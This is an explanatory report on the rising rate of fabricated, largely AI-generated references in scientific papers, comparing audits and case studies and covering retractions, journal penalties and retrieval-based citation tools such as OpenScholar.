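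CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. CIDRAP calls this the fabrication rate, but it must be the rate of papers with fabricated references. The whole audit found 11.4 such papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and only 11.4 fits as an average of the two groups.

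Most affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In the worst example CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. The fabricated references credited real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow subject.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called it simplistic because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. Hosseini's objection concerns the harm done, and it would apply equally to Zhao's estimate. Flemyng's concerns the count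 itself, because readers can't tell why the system found so few fabricated references without knowing what its filters discarded.

### Why the two counts differ so much

At monthly rates from late 2025, Zhao's figure for fabricated references is about 24 times Topaz's. Topaz's collection grew by about 66,000 papers a month, which at 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers comes to about 340 a month, compared with Zhao's 8,140. Comparing Zhao's one-month figure with Topaz's three-year total of 4,046 exaggerates the gap, because fabricated references were rare for much of those three years.

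The size of the collections does not explain this. Topaz's team had slightly more than 55,000 papers a month, about ten times Zhao's sample.

The most likely reason is the requirement for a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if someone or some program had attached another paper's number to it. The rest went uncounted. The 23% of references without an identifier are therefore likely to include fabricated ones at a higher rate than the other 77%. If the rates were equal, including them would raise the count by only 30%.

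A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch article makes this argument and suggests that publishers or PubMed Central attached many of those numbers, using software that picks the closest record. The reader also describes a materials science paper with at least nine apparently hallucinated references, whose listed authors include "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The references' DOIs do not resolve. The journal is not in PubMed Central, so the audit could not have included these references.

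Zhao's figures imply that PubMed Central gained about 3 million references in August 2025. If 23% lacked an identifier, about 690,000 were excluded. To make up the difference, some 7,800 of these, or 1.1%, would have to be fabricated, which is plausible for entries that no database has recognised. If Zhao's estimate is right and the identifier rule explains the whole difference, a hand check of 1,000 such references from late 2025 should find about eleven fabricated ones.

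Zhao's estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that the ordinary failure rate stayed constant after 2022. If authors began to cite more reports, software and web pages, and GPT-4o-mini did not remove them all, the method would count the increase as hallucination. The two teams also treat reworded titles differently. Topaz's team treated them as errors and did not count them as fabricated. Zhao's method allows small differences but would count a heavily reworded title as nonexistent, even if the author meant to cite a real paper.

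Zhao's numbers for PubMed Central also do not fit together easily. A rate of 0.27% with 51 references per paper means about 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. If only two or three more papers in 100 had become affected, each would need about five to seven, so the references would not be thinly spread. Some of them may be in papers that already had an unmatched reference for ordinary reasons, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

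A correction to a much smaller audit shows how wrong an automated count can be. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter rechecked them against the authors' original files instead of text extracted from PDFs. None of the 939 supposed phantom citations was fabricated. Of these, 652 were verifiable references to real works, and 208 matched no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables and broken lines.

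The corrected audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), all of which the first version had missed. Nine were blends of real works, and two of those gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them.

Zhao's design partly protects against the fault in İlter's first version. PDF extraction also garbled titles before 2023, so subtracting the earlier rate removes any constant error. İlter's corrected figure is below Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv, though of a similar order of magnitude, and about ten times the rate implied by Topaz's count for late 2025. Because 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, the figure cannot show which of the other two rates is more accurate. The surveys also cover a different field from Topaz's papers.

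### *Nature*'s sample of 4,000 publications

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), an analysis for *Nature*'s news pages, provides better evidence on the gap. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a British company that sells reference checking to publishers. The company took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It ranked them by how many serious reference problems each had and how much the problems resembled a language model's errors.

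*Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious papers by hand. In 65 papers, they found at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the flagged references were real. The remaining 13 were unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

That gives 65 affected publications out of about 4,000, or 1.6%. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 would be affected. This is an estimate of publications, so it is not comparable with Zhao's 146,932 references. It also holds only if five large publishers are representative of all the others. Naddaf and Quill quote Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science, who expects smaller publishers to do worse because they have less money for checking.

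Grounded AI profits if publishers worry about fabricated references, but the reporters' own checks make the 65 cases more credible than a vendor's count alone. The sample probably contains more than 65, since a few hundred other publications had some risk of fabricated references and nobody checked them by hand.

This rate is over seven times Topaz's rate for 2025 (one paper in 458, or 0.22%), although the sample covers all subjects, not only biomedicine. The difference and the flaw in the identifier rule suggest that Topaz's count is far below the true number. Zhao's estimate is probably closer, but it could easily be two or three times too high.

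### Conference papers

Computer science researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and many audits have examined conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and they checked the candidate references in each by hand, stopping if they found a hallucinated one. They found 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference.

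The number of papers with fabricated references rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The share reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of 2025. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference turned out to be affected, compared with 61% of those with four.

Xu and colleagues used a similar method on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sixteen people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references and confirmed 739 as invalid. An average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid reference from 2020 to 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. The 2020–2024 rate accounts for more than half of the 2025 figure, although some of the references counted in that earlier rate are real works cited with wrong titles.

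Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences. They found no untraceable or reworded titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, across 13 of 353 papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers. The count at the field's main conference rose from 3 in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

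Some of the counts for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, come from GPTZero, a New York company that sells tools that detect AI-written text and false references. According to The Decoder, GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted for 2025 and confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of them. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired the company to screen submissions, so GPTZero has a direct commercial interest in the problem it measures.

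GPTZero published examples, so anyone can check them. One cites "Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models" by "John Doe and Jane Smith". The authors are plainly invented, but a real paper has that title, which makes this an erroneous reference. *Testing Our Foundations* also counts such entries.

The available numbers for ICLR cover submissions, many of which were never published. Bienz and colleagues cite a report that 60 of 300 sampled submissions (20%) contained a hallucination. GPTZero's screening of over 700,000 citations gave a lower figure. Naddaf and Quill report that it flagged 9,000 citations for checking by hand, and the conference's chairs said that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. That is about 5% of the roughly 20,000 submissions, and not every flag was correct.

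*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest figure for published papers. It found that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references in 2025. Some award-winning papers were affected. Likely hallucinated references usually made up less than 1% of all references.

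The following table shows how much these shares depend on the rule for counting. All the figures are shares of papers from 2025:

| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | Titles in no database, but with a PubMed identifier | 0.22% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | Missing works, and some real titles with false authors | 1.1% |
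| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Titles not found, or badly wrong | 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | Missing works | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | Missing works, or at least two wrong details | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences | Missing or reworded titles | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two missing works or badly wrong author lists | About 5% |

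The two NeurIPS results differ almost fivefold, even though Russinovich's team required two bad references per paper and GPTZero only one. Author lists probably explain much of the difference. Bienz and colleagues found more references with mostly wrong authors (46) than with missing or reworded titles (38), so including author errors can change a count a great deal. Russinovich's team also used software to settle doubtful cases, while GPTZero reported only those it had confirmed.

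In final checks before its 2026 conference, ACL (2026) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work, and human experts confirmed each case. The conference rejected these papers, so a count of its published proceedings should exclude them.

### Did language models cause the rise?

Some authors have said that their false references came from language models. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fake papers, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a distorted version of one of his preprints. Brett Duane, one of the paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that the corrupted citation began as a language model's suggestion. Other references contain details that a person copying from a real paper would be unlikely to write. The Decoder mentions an arXiv number given as "2305.XXXX", and Sakai's team found a reference to a preprint "Anticipated for NeurIPS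 2024".

The evidence for the rest is statistical. Zhao's team used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much each arXiv field uses language models. Fields with more use had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held for individual papers. Other factors, such as an influx of inexperienced authors into fast-growing fields, could explain part of the correlation, but those authors may also be the ones who rely on models most.

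The timing also fits, though less closely than some accounts suggest. Topaz's team found the sharpest rise from mid-2024 and attributed the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to publication, which takes 100 to 200 days in medicine. But that delay would put the first affected papers in mid-2023. Zhao's team also found that the steepest growth began in mid-2024, and three of its four collections consist of preprints, which have no such delay. It attributes the rise to AI search and research assistants that assemble citations automatically. Xu and colleagues also point to AI agents, because the rate they measured barely changed until 2025. Neither team tested this explanation against the simpler possibility that more people had started using chatbots for references.

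According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible contributor. The team found two authors at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, which together had 15 fabricated references on fashionable subjects. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the highest rates of fabricated references were mostly at large open-access publishers, where paper mills tend to be active.

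Paper mills cannot easily explain the rise at the leading AI conferences. They also existed before 2022, so something must have made their references worse since then, and the obvious candidate is that they too began using language models. Topaz thinks that in many of the papers with one or two fabricated references, the authors made an honest mistake by not checking what an AI tool gave them.

The other possibility is that PubMed Central's rate rose because it began indexing weaker journals, without any change in how people write. That would not explain the rise in arXiv and SSRN, or affect Bienz's comparison of the same four conferences before and after language models became common. Bienz's team also checked the flagged references by hand, so gaps in a database cannot account for their result.

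Language models are therefore very likely the main cause, but nobody has measured their exact share. Examining a single reference rarely reveals where it came from. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that neither of the two large audits shows who or what wrote any given reference. All four of Bienz's conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations.

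One of Bienz's cases looks more deliberate. The cited paper appeared in no journal or proceedings, but it was on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers. Someone had uploaded it, with empty figures, on the day the citing paper was due, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers.

Some authors also cite nonexistent papers without having used a model. Sakai's team traced one false reference to a Google Scholar entry that wrongly listed a paper as presented at ACL 2024. An author who copied that entry would have had good reason to think the paper was real.

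## How false references pass review and spread

Co-authors, preprint server moderators, and journal editors and reviewers could all catch a fabricated reference before it becomes permanent. Researchers who have followed such references through these stages found that most were not caught. Some then turn up in other papers' reference lists and in the databases that people use to check whether a work exists.

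### From the draft to the journal

Even careful authors can miss false references. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, described the near miss that prompted the audit in a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools invent things, had checked every reference. Even so, a false reference added by the chatbot survived several rounds of revision until the journal's editor asked about it.

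arXiv's moderators and screening software decide whether a submission belongs on the site, but they do not audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent references still pass moderation.

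These figures are consistent if the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references. Moderators seem to stop fabricated references as a side effect of rejecting weak papers, and most fabricated references are in papers that don't look weak enough to reject.

Zhao's team also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The sample leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, so this figure doesn't measure how likely a fabricated reference is to get through peer review. It may also be a little high if it includes references to real but obscure works, which authors have no reason to remove. Still, it suggests that reviewers and copy editors seldom remove false references from papers that journals accept.

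Journals may catch more fake references by rejecting papers outright. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work. Grounded AI sells that software, and the comparison involves different sets of papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, reported rejecting a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. The authors could still send those papers to a journal that checks less.

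A journal's scientific impact is only a rough guide to how reliable its references are. Zhao's team ranked the journals in PubMed Central by impact and found markedly fewer hallucinated references in the top tenth and markedly more in the bottom tenth. For the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear relation to impact.

### The *PNAS* commentary

On 29 September 2025, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published "Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain". The journal retracted the commentary, by two researchers at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel, on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"), describe the case in Chinese, based on the retraction notice.

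The authors had PubMed identifiers for the works they wanted to cite. They used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn those numbers into formatted references and submitted the result without checking it. The commentary listed a little over a dozen references, most of which do not appear in any public database. When the journal's editors noticed citations they could not verify, the authors explained what they had done.

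The task did not need a language model, because ordinary reference software can look up each identifier and copy the details from PubMed. The identifier gives no clue to the paper's subject, so a model that doesn't look it up can only guess. Copilot probably answered from memory, since a lookup should have returned real papers.

In this case, a model apparently corrupted a correct reference list, which the experiments on fabrication had not tested. The case also weakens the common inference that a fabricated reference proves the author never read the source. These authors may have read every paper they meant to cite, although readers of the commentary could not tell.

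Wikipedia has a similar problem, but with wrong identifiers instead of wrong titles. For *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, Polygnotus (2026) collected the titles of PubMed records 1 to 1,000 and searched Wikipedia for articles that cite them. A 1975 paper on the sedative lorazepam and sexual disorders was cited in an article about a fish, and the chloroplast paper was cited in a list of Chicago's tallest buildings. Polygnotus's explanation is that language models have learned that encyclopedia articles contain these identifiers but not what they are for. A check that only tests whether an identifier works would pass all of these citations.

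The *PNAS* commentary also included an AI-generated figure, which the journal forbids unless the AI software is the subject of the research. The retraction therefore does not show that *PNAS* would retract a paper over its references alone.

### Other retractions and spoiled public reports

Other journals have retracted papers over fabricated references, at varying speeds:

| Publication | Published | Retracted |
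|---|---|---|
| Study of fertility in Hong Kong, *China Population and Development Studies* | October 2025 | 15 December 2025 |
| Paper on biased medical algorithms, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Commentary, *PNAS* | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Editorial, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | May 2026 | By 19 November 2026 |

The first author of the Hong Kong study was a doctoral student. The senior author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, asked the journal to retract it and gave up a post as associate dean. An American high-school student wrote the medical ethics paper, using AI to find and understand sources. Its journal also had evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details.

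Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) describes the last case in the table. The journal's editors wrote the editorial, which was about attacks on academic freedom, and could not explain how the false references got into it.

Asking a chatbot to check a reference list is not a reliable safeguard. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper that cited a nonexistent article attributed to Ivan Oransky, one of the site's founders. One of those responsible for the paper said they had asked ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes.

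Public bodies have published false references too. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. The Australian government commissioned a report on research integrity that included an invented reference to work by Oransky and a co-founder. Zhao and colleagues point to a prominent US report on children's health that contained fake citations. Trump administration officials played them down, according to *Science*.

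In November 2026, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine postponed publication of a report on retractions after *Science* found sources in it that looked fabricated (בליזובסקי, 2026, *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, in Hebrew). The panel behind the report had recommended that journals resolve complaints about papers within 25 weeks. Later that month, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a report on retractions, evidently the same one, as re-released after corrections.

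Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common outside science and less likely to be corrected, because policy memos and clinical notes have no equivalent of a citation index. This is plausible but unmeasured, since nobody has audited a large sample of government reports the way two teams have audited papers.

### What publishers do afterwards

The cases above are exceptions. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 Peer-Reviewed Medical Papers Have Fake Citations*, an announcement from Topaz's university, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the team's audit. That leaves about 45 of the 2,810 papers with a correction, a retraction or some other notice.

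Part of the reason is that journals now take about three years to retract a flawed paper, according to בליזובסקי's article, and most of the affected papers dated from 2025 or later, judging by the audit's yearly rates. Many publishers probably did not know about the false references until Topaz's team looked for them. The share with no action should therefore fall as publishers work through the list. The four retractions in the table took about two to nine months, but slower cases from the same period would not appear there yet.

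Editors and ethicists disagree about what publishers should do with the rest. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, wrote in *The Lancet* that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They expect this to make authors check their references more closely. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper with 18 false references out of 30 but would correct one with a single false reference in a passing remark.

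People disagree partly about what a false reference shows. An invented source for a background sentence does very little to undermine a paper's findings, but it may be enough to show that the authors can't be trusted. A peer reviewer commenting under Retraction Watch's article took the second view, writing that a fabricated citation proves the authors neither read the cited work nor wrote the paper. The first part of that claim is wrong in the *PNAS* case, where the authors had read the cited work but were still careless.

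Reviews summarise earlier studies and bibliometric studies count them, so their references are data, and inventing one resembles inventing a measurement. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argue that this should count as research misconduct when the references directly support the conclusions. For lesser cases, Hosseini still wants a public correction, even if the authors disclosed their use of AI and the findings are unaffected.

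Outsiders do much of the work of getting papers corrected. In January 2026, Guillaume Cabanac used PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, to report the dental paper that had distorted one of his preprints. The journal corrected it in March. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, has flagged more than 500 papers there for identifiers that lead nowhere or to the wrong work.

Scholars who receive false credit usually have to find out for themselves. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception from March 2026, when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson and others about hallucinated citations involving their work.

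### How copying turns a false reference into a record

Many researchers copy references from other papers' lists without opening the works, so a false reference can spread without a language model generating it again. Google Scholar may also create an entry marked "[CITATION]" when it finds a reference in a paper but can't match it to a document. Someone who searches for the title then finds this entry and may conclude that the work exists.

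Zhao and colleagues found that some of the unmatched references in their audit had no link to any real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate of these rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections. This is the best evidence that fabricated references are getting into a tool people use to detect them.

The same false reference appearing in two papers is weak evidence of copying. The authors may have copied it from a shared source, or they may have asked the same model similar questions and received the same invented reference. Distinguishing these cases would require tracing the order in which the citing papers appeared and checking whether the later authors had used the earlier papers.

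Copying alone can spread phantom references, though, and it did so before chatbots existed. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, investigated a reference that many people assumed a chatbot had invented. It credits two education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, with a work they did not write, though they have published on similar subjects. Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that he found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. Language models existed in 2019, but few people used them to write papers.

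In *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017), Anne-Wil Harzing described how nearly 400 papers had cited "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly from 2000, which does not exist. The reference was a sample in a publisher's instructions to authors, and people had left it in their reference lists or copied it from others who had.

These cases make the new false references more worrying. Harzing's phantom reference started as one template, but language models now produce many thousands of different false references a year, and each could spread in the same way. Most probably won't, because few people will see and copy a reference that appears only in one little-read paper.

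A false reference can also affect papers that don't cite it directly. Tay points out that a researcher may cite a paper that looks sound but that a journal later retracts because of its references. If the researcher relied on that paper's claims without checking the evidence, the error has already spread. Topaz told 林 that the affected papers stay online without a warning and that other papers continue to cite them. One reader noticed that the *Lancet* letter cites one of its examples of papers with fake references, and that, as far as the reader could see, nobody had cited that paper before.

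### Generated papers and an invented disease

The false references discussed so far are to works that don't exist. A language model can also write a whole bad paper, which someone then puts online. A reference to such a paper is not fabricated, and a title search will confirm that the paper exists.

Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT tends to leave behind, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They identified 139 papers whose authors appeared to have used the model without saying so. Most were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, but 19 were in indexed ones, and Google Scholar listed them all alongside ordinary research. The search could find only papers that contained such phrases, so the total number is unknown.

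Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wrote two false papers to test what would happen to them. They described "bixonimania", an invented condition. Its symptoms included sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She credited the papers to a fictional author and uploaded them to a preprint server in early 2024. Within weeks, major AI systems were describing the condition as real, according to the part of *Nature*'s account that Library Learning Space reposted.

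The papers were obvious fakes. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots can be misled even when the information is "painfully obvious" nonsense. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on nurse.org, reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India also failed to notice and cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted it after the hoax came out.

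This is a single experiment, and it used an invented word, so any person or system looking up bixonimania would find only the two preprints. A false claim about asthma would appear alongside thousands of sound papers. But researchers are most likely to ask for help with unusual terms and narrow subjects, and earlier tests found that models invent the most references in those areas.

### Retracted papers in models' answers

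A retraction is supposed to stop people from relying on a paper, but the notice often sits on the publisher's page while older copies circulate without it. Mike Thelwall and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would flag problems with such papers, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. They gave it the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or seriously criticized papers and asked it to judge each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or such criticism, and ChatGPT rated most of the papers as internationally excellent or better.

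Thelwall's team deliberately did not ask ChatGPT whether the papers had been retracted, because an ordinary user would not. The result therefore does not show whether ChatGPT could have found the retractions if told to look.

Tools built for research had the same problem in a smaller test that beSpacific reposted from a news report. The tester asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch's database and other sources, and in a later test it cited only five.

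That improvement is encouraging because it came from better data, without a new model. But it depends on someone having issued a retraction, and nearly all the papers in Topaz's audit had no notice for a tool to find.

### The predicted loop through training data

Developers train language models partly on open-access papers. Zhao and colleagues predict a feedback loop in which future models learn today's fabricated references and repeat them to new authors, but they did not test this. Topaz told Retraction Watch that better models will not remove the false references already in print.

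The closest thing to a demonstration involves a meaningless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", rather than a reference. The phrase has appeared in around twenty papers. In an article for The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to scans of papers from the 1950s, where software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Much later, the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, perhaps because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

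Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the scanned papers to continue. GPT-3 and several later models produced the meaningless phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. An error in the literature can therefore enter a model's weights and recur in several later generations of models. The experiment doesn't show how many of the twenty or so papers got the phrase from a model.

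Chatbots that repeated the invented disease bixonimania more likely found the preprints through web search than in their training data, although the case is sometimes described as a training-data problem. They repeated it within weeks, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. If web search was the source, removing or labelling a false document can stop the error from spreading this way fairly quickly. Errors stored in a model's weights would last until the developer retrained it.

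Fabricated references may feed back only weakly into later models. Models recall heavily cited papers best, so they are unlikely to learn a fabricated reference that appears in one paper. But they could learn one that hundreds of authors have copied, like Harzing's phantom reference, as well as a real paper cited equally often. The greater danger may be that copying and database entries make a false reference common enough for models to learn.

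Researchers could test for the loop directly by taking fabricated references first printed on a known date and asking models trained before and after that date for papers on the same subjects, with search switched off. If only the later models gave the same false titles, the loop would be real. None of the audits has included this test.

### New checks and penalties

Since 2025, preprint servers, conferences and journals have introduced rules aimed at fabricated references. Some only check submissions, while others penalise the authors:

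| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| arXiv | Bans authors for a year for unchecked model output, including hallucinated references |
| ICLR 2026 | Screened submissions and rejected those with confirmed hallucinated references |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and does not let the authors resubmit it |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references |
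| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the errors are minor |
| Frontiers | Flags suspect references at submission with its own AI tool |
| *Science Technology and Engineering* (China) | Retracts published papers and bans all their authors for three to five years, or for life |

The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes the response as patchy, and the table supports this. For the same false reference, an author could lose access to arXiv for a year, lose a place in a conference, or only have to make a short revision. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, says the publisher doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to judge.

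The Chinese journal's rule, which it announced on 10 October 2026, is the strictest and also the broadest. 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, reports in Chinese that the journal's definition of forged references includes several practices:

- inventing a work or its bibliographic details
- citing a real work that does not match the text, so as to manufacture support for an argument
- padding the list with works the authors have not read
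- presenting a second-hand citation as if the authors had consulted the original

The journal may also inform the authors' employers and funders. Two days later the history journal *Shi Lin* banned authors from using AI-generated references without verifying them.

The rule against manufactured support is harder to apply than the rule against nonexistent works, since an editor has to judge the author's purpose. Penalties for nonexistent works also need care because automated checkers make mistakes, as İlter's corrected audit showed. Frontiers finds possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, but its head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some of these turn out to be fine. Banning an author for life over a false alarm would be much worse than sending an unnecessary email.

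There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works. Screening has a direct effect, because a paper that ICLR rejects does not appear in its proceedings. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that the journals use automated checks and have found no false citations in their published papers. This is the publisher's own account, and it excludes any false citations the checks missed.

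It is harder to tell whether penalties deter authors, because Zhao's data end in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, too early to reflect most of them. The share of affected biomedical papers was still rising at the end of Topaz's audit, but authors had submitted many of those papers months earlier. A fall in published cases from 2027 onwards could mean that authors had become more careful, that journals were catching more cases, or that newer models were fabricating fewer references. To separate these explanations, publishers would have to report how many fabricated references they find in submissions as well as how many reach print.

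## Tests of tools that find or check references

Rules against fabricated references work only if authors can avoid fabricating references and editors can find fabricated ones without checking every entry by hand. A search tool can give a model real papers to cite before it writes, and afterward a checker can look up each reference in an index.

### How the two remedies work

Retrieval before writing usually takes these steps:

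1. The developer splits a large collection of papers into short passages. Software turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into numbers in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. Another model compares each passage with the question and puts the most relevant ones first.
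4. The language model receives the top passages, each with a label, and writes an answer that cites the labels.
5. Software replaces each label with the stored details of the paper.

A model that can cite only by label cannot invent a paper, though it can attach the wrong label to a sentence. Some of the risk of invented papers returns if the product lets the model write out the reference itself.

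A checker works on a finished list:

1. It extracts the references from the file.
2. It splits each reference into title, authors, year and other details.
3. It searches one or more indexes for the closest record.
4. It scores how well the reference and the record agree, and flags the reference if the score is too low.

Looking up a reference in a database shows only whether it matches a record. To find an unsupported citation, a tool also has to get the text of the cited paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

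### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score support with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose a model writes four sentences about a drug:

| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers blood pressure. | A and B | Yes, both do |
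| It works within two weeks. | C | Yes |
| It is safe in pregnancy. | D | No, D studied only men |
| It costs less than older drugs. | None | No |

Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Leaving out citation D would have raised precision to 100% without making the answer any better supported, so researchers report both measures. They often combine them into an *F1 score*, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 60% here.

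Scoring rules vary between tests. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives a recall score of zero to a factual claim that needs a citation but has none. But its precision test accepts a citation when the source supports only "some key points" of the statement, so a stricter test would score the same answer lower.

Neither measure is a fabrication rate. A fabricated reference lowers precision exactly as much as a real paper on the wrong subject does.

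### OpenScholar

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar to answer scientific questions from retrieved papers, and published their results in *Nature* in February 2026. Lead author Akari Asai told the university the team first tried giving a model Google's search data. That version might cite irrelevant papers, rely on a single paper or take something from a blog post, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026).

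The team therefore built its own index, which holds more than 45 million papers dated up to October 2024, divided into about 250 million passages (Asai, 2024, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*). The smaller version of OpenScholar uses an 8-billion-parameter model that the team adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1. A larger version runs the same search and correction steps with GPT-4o.

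OpenScholar also generates feedback on its own drafts. After the model writes an answer from the first set of passages, it lists what needs improving. The system then searches for more papers and the model revises the answer, a cycle that can repeat. The extra searches are meant to find citations for statements that still lack them.

To test the system, the team created ScholarQABench, which combines three existing sets of questions about single papers with four new sets of questions that require several papers. The new sets contain 1,451 questions in biomedicine, 1,308 in neuroscience, 100 in computer science and 108 across several fields. Experts wrote reference answers to the 108 multi-field questions, spending about an hour on each.

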